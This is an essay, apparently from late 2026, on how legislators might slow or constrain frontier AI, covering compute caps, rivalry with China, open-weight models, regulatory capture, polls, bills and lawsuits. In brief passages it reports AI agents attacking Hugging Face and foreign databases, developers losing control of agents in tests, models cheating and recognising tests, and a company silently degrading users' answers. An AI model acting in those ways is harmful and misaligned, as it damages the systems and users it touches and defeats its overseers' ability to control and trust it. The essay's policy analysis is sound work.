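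Suppose inspectors miss a stock of chips with 1% of the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and algorithmic progress cuts the required compute by two-thirds each year. The hidden chips will be enough after about 4.2 years, or about 8.4 years if the constraint halves the pace of that progress.

Limits on compute can slow algorithmic progress because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Calero adds that some advances appear only at large scale, and doubts that anybody could have made today's reasoning methods work on a model as small as GPT-2 (2019). This supports capping compute for research as well as for training. Published work and small experiments would continue, though, so the limits can gain years but probably not decades.

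### Would a pause stall alignment research?

Belrose also argued that a pause would hurt the alignment research it was meant to help. Without newer models to study, researchers would develop theories with too few experiments to show which were wrong. Belrose accepted that some good work would get done but doubted the field would benefit overall.

This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. Today's models cheat, hide what they have done and recognise when they are being tested, so researchers could learn a lot from them before needing stronger ones. A constraint can also leave safety work unrestricted. In Larsen and Dean's example, shifting compute away from capabilities research raises other research's share of compute from 4% to 11%.

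The cap would still hold back some alignment research, because Larsen and Dean count any work that makes AI more capable against it, even if that work also makes AI safer. That would include a lot of work on making agents reliable.

Belrose's argument is stronger against a long halt. Calero accepts that researchers may eventually run out of useful things to learn from one generation of models, and would then let capabilities advance before slowing them again. Carlsmith thinks such controlled advances would be difficult under an international agreement. The countries would need a shared way to judge whether the next step was safe, perhaps without showing one another their algorithms.

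### Rivals and China

A constraint on one company or country may cause leakage, where the activity moves to firms or places the constraint doesn't reach. For companies, *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) suggests a conditional pause, in which one frontier developer stops its capabilities research, moves those researchers to alignment and products, and starts again if its rivals don't pause too. The company might lose some ground, but it could keep competing.

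China is a harder case. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in December 2026 that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. This comparison leaves out the stronger models that American companies have not released, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

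If the United States slows down alone, the delay it gains before China catches up equals its lead, however much it slows. Suppose it leads by nine months and halves its pace while China continues at full speed. China catches up after 18 months, during which American AI makes nine months' progress, so the slowdown gains nine months. A complete halt would also gain nine months, with China catching up at the end of them. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from their cap would use up the whole lead, even on Amodei's highest figure for that lead.

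That calculation assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on America's. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it does, because Chinese companies train their models on American models' answers and could steal American algorithms and models. If slower American progress cut China's pace to three-quarters of what it is now, China would need 36 months to catch up instead of 18, and the delay would double to 18 months. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

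Theft could instead wipe out the lead overnight. According to Patel, Christiano fears that China could steal an American system during an explosion in AI progress. The American companies could then no longer slow down, even if they saw their models going wrong. Better security therefore makes a slowdown safer. This is a good argument for Anthropic's six weeks, and the estimate of two or three days leaves it out.

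Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead in months is the wrong measure. America has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute will matter more as AI does more of the research and other work. This advantage could survive a period in which Chinese models caught up. Even if China pooled all its compute in a single project while three American companies split America's equally, each company would still have three times as much as the Chinese project.

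The advantage depends on export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. Barnett and Scher think compute is a good target for control because dangerous training needs many chips, inspectors can find and count them, and only a few companies can make them. But China could eventually build its own supply of chips, and better algorithms would reduce how many it needs. So export controls can protect the advantage for a while, but they can't replace an agreement.

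Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. He would pause research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. The AI Futures Project's larger plan, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040.

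Critics doubt that enough countries would join. In the comments on Belrose's essay, one reader replied that people had said the same about nuclear weapons, and that governments had mostly contained them without a world government. Barnett and Scher also cite the treaties on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. They concede that the short-term benefits of most technologies restricted so far were modest, while AI's could be enormous.

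Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive, but according to Patel they agree that America should stop antagonising China if it expects to need a global treaty. The export controls that protect America's lead may make such a treaty harder to get. Amodei wants both the controls and a treaty, and welcomes a new hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents. Pursuing both might work if America offered to relax some controls in return for inspections. Otherwise, each year of strict controls gives China another reason to build its own chips, which no treaty partner could withhold.

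### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most capable of these open-weight models, so Raschka's three-month figure is also an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

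On these figures, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could be available to everyone within three to seven months. If open developers depend on copying the leaders, a constraint on frontier developers would delay both the first closed model with that ability and the first one anybody can download. But a cap that slows only the leaders may also let the others catch up, which would shorten the gap between the two.

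Open-weight models also limit how much a government can tax AI use, because businesses will switch to a downloaded model if the tax is too high. These models could also make an off switch useless if people could build something dangerous with the copies already on their computers. Nobody can recall a model once it is published, so legislators who want to keep the option of a halt should decide which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish, and do so before any model has them.

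## Check that the constraint does not itself concentrate power

A government that decides which models are too dangerous to publish also decides who may use them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI research group fast.ai, warned against giving anyone that power. It argued that if most people cannot use the strongest models, only groups rich enough to train them or willing to steal them will have them, and those groups could become more powerful than any state.

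People who take the dangers of AI seriously can still worry that a constraint will concentrate power. It might impose costs that only large companies can afford, leave officials dependent on the companies they oversee, or create monitoring powers that a government could use against its citizens.

### Compliance costs that shut out small rivals

Suppose a law costs every developer, large or small, $10 million a year in auditors, lawyers and reports. The figure is invented, but many compliance costs are roughly fixed.

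| Developer's annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if every developer pays | Cost if the law exempts developers below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $510 million | 2% | 2% |
| $490 million | 2% | Nothing |
| $50 million | 20% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the smallest developer pays a share of its revenue 200 times as large as the largest developer's. A revenue threshold like the one in the American state laws removes that burden but penalizes growth. If the developer with $490 million in revenue makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, growing to $510 million earns it $4 million but costs it $10 million. It would have to reach $540 million to break even. Duties that increase gradually with size would avoid this.

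The cost of an audit hardly matters at the frontier itself, because any company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford the audit. The training run in the earlier tax example needed $1.4 billion of compute, so a $10 million audit would add less than 1% to the cost.

Delay threatens competition much more than compliance costs do. If a startup spends $100 million a month on staff and data centres, waiting six months for a licence costs it $600 million, or 60 times the yearly compliance bill. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits. A licensing law meant to protect new entrants should therefore give officials a deadline, and extend it only when they can name the evidence they still need.

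Customers can also favour large companies after a new law, even if small ones can afford to comply. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that in the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had faded by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Exempting small AI developers wouldn't prevent this, and business customers might even avoid an exempt developer because nobody had audited it. Small developers should be able to volunteer for the audit at a subsidised price.

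Constraints on compute could also encourage concentration, because an agency whose powers all depend on a few large data centres has a reason to want development to stay there. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers how regulators might respond if large training runs stopped being the main source of new capabilities. It warns that looking for another bottleneck to control, or creating one, could make the industry more concentrated and give companies more chances to profit from the rules.

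### Regulators who depend on the companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the agency or legislature meant to oversee it. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory, thought this was the normal result of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the milder view that regulation tends over time to reflect the preferences of concentrated industries, but is not always useless or harmful. It considers the tendency stronger where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources, all of which are true of frontier AI.

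After a few years, an official who judges new AI models may sincerely come to see the problem as their developers do, even if nobody takes a bribe. To judge a model, the official may have to ask its developer how the model works, which tests are meaningful and what would count as a failure. Most people with the necessary expertise have worked for a developer or could earn far more by joining one.

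The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because the agency lacked the staff and expertise to do it all. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress then tightened the FAA's control over company employees who certify planes on its behalf. An AI agency with a small budget would also be tempted to let developers check themselves.

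*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator partly because of the risk of capture. Private auditors can also be captured if developers choose and pay them. According to the same paper, large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out. This weakens the suspicion that any company asking for regulation must want a licensing requirement to protect itself from rivals.

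Industry influence can also prevent regulation. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies blocked them for years. If he is right, avoiding regulation for fear of capture does not reduce the companies' influence.

### Monitoring that a government could turn on citizens

Hendrycks now wants "a more blunt intervention". Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* that he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs at the New York Times' DealBook Summit on November 18. Companies could still sell access to existing models and make them more secure and reliable. Narrow systems would be exempt, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, replied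 on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Whether Hodak is right depends on how much compute the forbidden training needs. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips a year, at the 40% efficiency assumed in the tax example. Inspectors can find that many chips without reading anybody's messages. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months.

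| Years from now | Chips needed at that rate of progress | Chips needed if progress is half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79,000 | 79,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 9,900 |
| 8 | 20 | 1,200 |

Because twenty chips fit in a cupboard, a government that still wanted to prevent the same training after eight years might have to search offices and homes. Hodak's description would then be close to the truth, but it is an exaggeration for a pause of two or three years.

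*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same facts to argue for acting soon. It says that a ban today would not need to be very invasive, and that banning one more technology would not produce totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties did not. It acknowledges that dangerous development might be possible on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, likewise argues that the more a government lets dangerous capabilities spread early on, the more invasive later enforcement becomes.

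To keep the number of chips needed for a given AI capability from falling, a government has to slow research on algorithms, which means monitoring researchers as well as data centres. Carlsmith finds even compute monitoring somewhat frightening, and he thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret algorithmic research would be far worse, even with AI tools to protect privacy. A legislator who shares his fear should prefer a limit on compute and accept that it will become less effective over time.

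Governments can also misuse the power to shut models down. When an export-control order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on June 12, 2026, the US government cited national security but gave the company no specific reasons, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

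The order may have been justified, but customers lost access to the models for more than two weeks, and the public couldn't evaluate the reasons for it. Since the government already had this power, a new law could restrict it by requiring written reasons in addition to the 14-day limit on suspensions.

A bill before Congress in August would have let the Department of Homeland Security throttle or terminate a model during a "loss-of-control scenario". OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only weeks before. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, the head of Hugging Face wanted companies to report such attacks publicly but stopped short of supporting the bill.

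### Who would control an international project

Carlsmith worries less about domestic regulation than about international restraint. The FAA can ground planes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can reject drugs without making these products themselves or having to merge the companies they oversee. An AI regulator could likewise read each company's safety case in confidence while the companies kept competing.

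Countries that distrust one another would find this much harder. To get approval for its next model, the United States might have to show inspectors its most secret methods. It would fear that an inspector secretly working for China would pass them on, and China would have the same fear about American agents. The countries could avoid that problem by sharing everything in a single joint project, or one country could become powerful enough to impose the rules on the rest. In either case, whoever decided what others could build would also control the most capable AI.

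An agreement that only limits compute avoids part of this danger, because inspectors can count chips without learning how a model works. But it offers no way to approve the next step, so the parties would eventually have to choose between an indefinite halt and sharing more secrets. Carlsmith suggests that neutral evaluators or AI-assisted checks might help, but does not claim that either would be enough.

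He also points out that restraint could reduce the concentration of power by giving countries time to adapt their institutions. Even a government that doubted the danger of misaligned AI might join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. The effect depends on the agreement's design, because a treaty that lets several countries keep their own projects is much less likely to concentrate power than a single project, even if the single project would be easier to supervise.

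### The case for broad access

Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, grants that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But in a July 2026 essay, *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he criticizes what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do the most advanced work only if a few private companies allow it. His example is a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

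His second argument, about safety, is that a danger to the whole species is a reason to have more researchers studying it, because medicine, aviation and engineering improved when many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a "research commons", paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, that would give scientists from many institutions frontier-scale compute and access to the best models.

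A constraint doesn't rule out the commons. The commons could hold a licence and meet the same security rules as a company, and a tax on frontier developers could help fund it. The commons would also give regulators experts who don't depend on a developer for salary or access.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist born under a dictatorship in Egypt, regards concentrated power as the greatest risk from AI. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a "Singleton" world, which relies on one supremely powerful and well-designed AI, with a "Plural" world, where almost everybody has powerful AI and people can check one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world but thinks historical evidence favours it, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI is different.

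In a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026), he adds that defenders need good AI to secure their own systems, and that developers could use one another's models to check their own. Both points are strongest for software, where a defender can find and repair a flaw within hours. But a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a virus takes to spread. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), which also opposes centralisation, accepts that nobody should give an unverified stranger a system that can materially help make a pathogen. It proposes letting the public choose openly between access, anonymity and safety, since a system this powerful can't offer everyone all three.

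Naam says he would reconsider if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction, so his disagreement with Hendrycks is mostly about the size of the danger. Someone who thinks the next generation of models could escape human control should find Naam's case unpersuasive for those models, but can accept it for the weaker ones most people use. A law could then restrict a few extremely capable systems and leave the rest alone.

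### Concentration without a constraint

Konwinski describes access to frontier AI as already narrowing without any licensing requirement. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* warns that a handful of companies could control the bottlenecks that everyone else depends on, including data. The blog post *All Watched Over* (2026) suggests that concentration may be the "default path", with power going to a few organisations or to AI itself. It rejects both that outcome and reserving advanced AI for the government and a few laboratories.

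The fair comparison is therefore between the concentration a constraint would cause and the concentration that would happen anyway. Naam thinks there would be little concentration without a constraint. *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)* reports that the lead in model capability changed hands 14 times in 12 months. Only four companies held that lead, however, so his figures show strong competition within a very small group. That competition protects customers from high prices, but it gives the public little say over what the four companies build. It could also end abruptly if one of them automated its research first.

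Taxes have an advantage over licences here, because officials don't have to choose who may compete. A charge for each unit of compute takes most from the largest users, and the government can spread the proceeds across the population. This holds only at moderate rates, because a $10 billion fee for a frontier run would exclude all but the richest companies as firmly as a licence would. Sanders's tax, which would be paid in stock, would spread the income widely but give seven commissioners a great deal of control.

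### Design checks

Other industries have tried most of the obvious safeguards. Their record suggests that a legislator should look for the following in a draft law:

- **An agency that doesn't also promote AI.** The American Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and created a separate regulator. Separation alone wasn't enough. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission severely criticised the new regulator too.
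- **Separate bodies for monitoring and enforcement.** In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't write or enforce the rules. This lets it criticise the agency that does. After the 737 MAX crashes, it publicly faulted the assumptions about pilots' reactions that had gone into the plane's approval.
- **Funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies.** Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which agreed to review deadlines in return. Decisions became much faster, which helps small companies, but fees now provide nearly half of the agency's budget. An AI agency could copy the deadlines and have Congress set its budget independently of the fees.
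- **Published rules, with help for people who aren't from the industry.** Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Comments from businesses influenced the final rules, while comments from others did not. Inviting the public to comment is therefore a weak protection unless the law also pays for independent experts to take part.
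- **A court that hears both sides.** The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. Its judges often demanded changes first, but they normally heard only the government's lawyers. A court reviewing an order against an AI developer should hear the developer and an independent advocate for the public, in private if necessary.
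- **Limits on what inspectors may collect.** Inspectors can check a training limit with records of chips, electricity and computing jobs. The law should forbid them to collect users' conversations, and should bar the police and intelligence services from using the records for anything else. The executive needs these limits most, since nonplus traces more than half of the risk of a tiny group seizing control to routes that involve heads of government.
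- **Expiry dates, with public evidence before each renewal.** Congress repeatedly renewed the law that American intelligence agencies used to collect telephone records in bulk, while most citizens didn't know about the programme. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013. When the law next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse and replaced it with a narrower one. An AI agency should have to publish how often it used each power, against whom and with what result, well before legislators vote on whether to renew it.

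## Get a constraint adopted and enforced

For a law with all these safeguards to reduce risk, a legislature has to pass it, its supporters have to protect it from repeal, and officials have to enforce it. American polls suggest that winning public support is the easiest part.

### What the public wants

In a September poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample and larger for each party, so the Republican majority is less certain.

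In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Only about half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Opponents of constraint therefore often appeal to one of the public's lower priorities when they cite competition with China.

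Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found even broader support for independent safety standards. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A rule against misuse may therefore be easier to explain to voters than a rule requiring companies to get a licence for internal experiments.

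A YouGov poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), breaks down concern by party. Another poll, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), compares voters' fears with their priorities.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
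| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30; national | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | Do you support independent safety standards for AI companies? | 86% support |
| YouGov | September 18–21; US adults | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents, 29% of Republicans |
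| Jain | May 29–June 3; 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% say likely |
| Jain | The same | Which two issues matter most to you? | 6% include AI |

The questions are paraphrases. None mentions a downside, and support for safety standards would probably fall if the question also mentioned higher prices or lost jobs. The public also seems to want less than Hendrycks's indefinite pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That preference fits a cap or a waiting period better than a ban.

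### Why concern does not decide elections

In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but left it out of their top two issues. They made up more than 90% of the voters who expected extinction. Jain, who directs political data at the magazine The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

Suppose a legislator represents 300,000 voters. If 6% of them rank AI among their top two issues, and a tenth of those would change their vote over it, taking a position on AI that 64% of the public supports gains the legislator at most 1,800 votes. If taking that position provoked an advertising campaign on an unrelated subject that turned 1% of all voters against the legislator, the legislator would lose 3,000 votes.

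Neither party has a clear reason to campaign on the issue, either. According to AP-NORC, 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. A party could still win over that last group.

Jain's poll came before the July break-in, so AI may matter more to voters now. Jain compares the issue to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, worries that voters won't care about AI until there is a crisis.

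Advocates can draft a good law before a crisis, because legislators in a hurry will use whatever text is available. Congress passed the Patriot Act, the basis for the bulk collection of telephone records, 45 days after the September 11 attacks.

### How a popular bill fails

California's SB 1047 shows that a bill can fail even after winning majorities in both houses. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit, and the attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

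Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and expense, regardless of use, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He had a point about fixed thresholds, but if small models worried him, he could have asked for a broader bill. A year later he signed the weaker SB 53. No law in the United States required outside audits until Illinois passed one in 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028. The veto therefore delayed mandatory audits by several years.

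Industry has since organised to influence elections as well as bills. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend $65 million on its own groups, mainly in state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. Public First Action hoped to raise at least $50 million, but if it raised that amount, its opponents would still have had almost four times as much. These sums date from before the main midterm campaign, so they understate what each side had by November.

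The cryptocurrency industry showed how such money works. In 2024 its political group, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a U.S. Senate candidate from California, on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Porter lost, perhaps for other reasons, but other candidates could see that the industry might spend against them too if they opposed it. Relying on money from a frontier developer is also awkward for the safety side. Anthropic's donations may help candidates who want strict rules, but those candidates may then hesitate to support a rule that Anthropic dislikes.

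### Why a tax needs fewer votes than a licence

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Budget reconciliation is a special procedure for taxes and spending that needs only a simple majority. Faivre and Cen think this makes a federal tax more achievable than many other rules when Congress is deadlocked. The procedure works as follows:

1. Both houses adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change taxes or spending by a certain amount.
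2. The committees write the bill.
3. The Senate debates it for no more than 20 hours, so opponents cannot block it by talking.
4. Any senator can challenge a provision under the Byrd rule. It excludes provisions that do not change federal revenue or spending, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. Keeping such a provision takes 60 votes.

In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to cut the tax penalty for lacking health insurance to zero, but kept the legal requirement to have it. A licence for frontier developers resembles that requirement, because it is meant to control conduct and any fee is incidental.

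| Measure | Could it pass through reconciliation? |
|---|---|
| Fee on training compute | Probably, because it raises revenue |
| Compute records needed to collect the fee | Probably, as a necessary part of the tax |
| Lower fee for developers that pass a safety audit | Possibly |
| Money for the government's AI testing centre | Probably |
| Fee so high that nobody would train | Doubtful, because it would raise no revenue |
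| Licence, training cap or emergency power | Almost certainly not |

These are predictions, and the Senate parliamentarian would advise on each one. The fifth row matters to anyone who hopes to pass a cap by writing it as a tax.

A lower fee for careful developers has a precedent. In 2022 Congress used reconciliation to charge oil and gas companies for excess methane, but exempted sites that met certain federal emission rules. The charge rewarded compliance without itself requiring it. A compute fee could similarly reward developers for keeping their monitoring on.

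Such a victory can also be fragile. Republicans used reconciliation in 2025 to postpone the methane charge until 2034. When one party passes a fee by a single vote, the other can undo it as soon as it has a majority, and companies that expect this may delay buying safeguards.

The president can also veto a tax, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Donald Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI, so until January 2029 an AI fee would probably have to be part of a larger package that he wanted to sign. If Republicans held either house, the package would also need some of their votes. According to Roll Call, Senator Mike Rounds opposes taxing AI because he thinks it would slow development or push it elsewhere, while Senator Josh Hawley called the push to tax AI companies "not bad". Hawley wants working people to have a say in how companies adopt AI, so a fee that pays for worker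 protection might attract him more than one that pays for alignment research.

In January, Amodei warned billionaires that if they did not support a good tax, they would get a bad one designed by a mob. He was writing about inequality, but the argument also applies to developers that would rather pay a risk-based fee than lose half their stock.

### Federal override of state laws

States have passed every American law written specifically for frontier developers, so opponents of these laws have tried to get Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money to satisfy the Byrd rule, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opponents of constraint can therefore use reconciliation too, if they can attach their aims to federal spending.

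They tried again that November with the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties sent a letter of protest (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the provision out. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the New York and Illinois laws are still due to take effect in January 2027.

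Companies reasonably complain that fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. But overriding state laws improves safety only if the federal rule that replaces them is at least as strict. The 2025 ban included no replacement. Advocates can accept a national standard that sets a minimum and lets states go further, but they should be wary of one that sets a maximum, particularly if a later Congress could weaken the standard and leave the override in place.

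### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their protections, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information.

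Bonta brought the case under two general laws, against unfair business practices and against public nuisances, which are activities that interfere with the rights of a whole community. So a state can bring a case against a frontier developer even if what happened falls outside SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. It also reports that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, each would owe $200,000. If it counted every misled customer, and there were a million, each would owe $2.5 billion. The state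 also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Finally, it wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, and such an order could work like a licence condition for one company.

OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. By early December the court had not ruled on the merits of Bonta's allegations.

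The case shows two limits of enforcing general law. It came almost four months after OpenAI announced the attack, and the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. A law that gave inspectors access in advance would avoid much of that dispute. Faivre and Cen point out that tax authorities already have the power and staff to audit companies, while governments struggle to hire AI experts. Tax auditors could help count compute, but they could not tell whether a sandbox was secure.

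Suing over incidents that a company has admitted may also lead other companies to disclose less. To avoid this problem, American aviation regulators waive penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report promptly. An AI law could do the same for prompt and complete reports while punishing concealment heavily.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

A second case challenges the companies for promising restraint. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on September 18. They want to represent all paid users in the country, and they allege that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

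The subscribers' main evidence is public. On September 12 Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed his proposals the same day. The subscribers also cite the July statement that employees of several companies signed. By early December the court had not decided whether any of this amounted to an illegal agreement.

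The subscribers may struggle to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts suggesting that rivals agreed, since rivals can act alike without an agreement. But if the companies did agree, good intentions might not protect them. The court ruled in 1978 that engineers could not ban competitive bidding on the ground that competition would endanger public safety.

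The suit leaves most options for constraint open, since the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. The legal risk comes from private promises between rivals, which is a strong argument for imposing the same limits by law. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said work on safety need not wait for one. Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition. A cap set by an agency would meet his objection better than a waiver, because the companies would not be setting their own pace.

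### Is advocacy worth funding?

In 2025 people working on AI governance argued over whether their field did too much research and too little advocacy. Those who wanted more advocacy said that researchers had already written many good proposals, but too few people were taking them to legislators and voters. They wanted to move money from governance research to advocacy and did not object to technical alignment research. They expected companies to adopt most good safety techniques soon after they were invented. The July break-in weakens that expectation, since OpenAI had protections it did not use, but it strengthens the case for advocacy.

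The best reply is that advocates need a bill worth passing. In Anthropic's draft bill, the words "without deference" could decide whether the government can win a case, and few legislators would notice them without expert help. Other critics doubt that advocates can out-lobby an industry that raises hundreds of billions of dollars. The Senate's 99–1 vote shows that industry can lose, though stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Research that produces and checks legal text therefore still deserves money, but another general paper on whether to regulate probably does not.

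In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay in Palladium magazine, Ben Landau-Taylor attacks the whole strategy, arguing in part that slowing AI development does not make it more careful. He is right to warn about delay by itself, since a company that has to wait six months can spend that time on the same reckless plan. In Jensen and colleagues' model, higher costs sometimes make firms less safe.

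Supporters of constraint can answer that a law can influence how a company uses the extra time by making permission or a lower fee depend on particular safeguards. Delay also helps researchers outside the company, whatever the company's attitude. Landau-Taylor's claim is therefore a reason to prefer constraints that reward or require care, but only a weak reason to abandon advocacy.

A rough calculation supports Grace's view, which she restated in November 2026, that too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to six million more deaths, while extinction would kill eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Many people who work on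 AI put the total risk at over a hundred times that.

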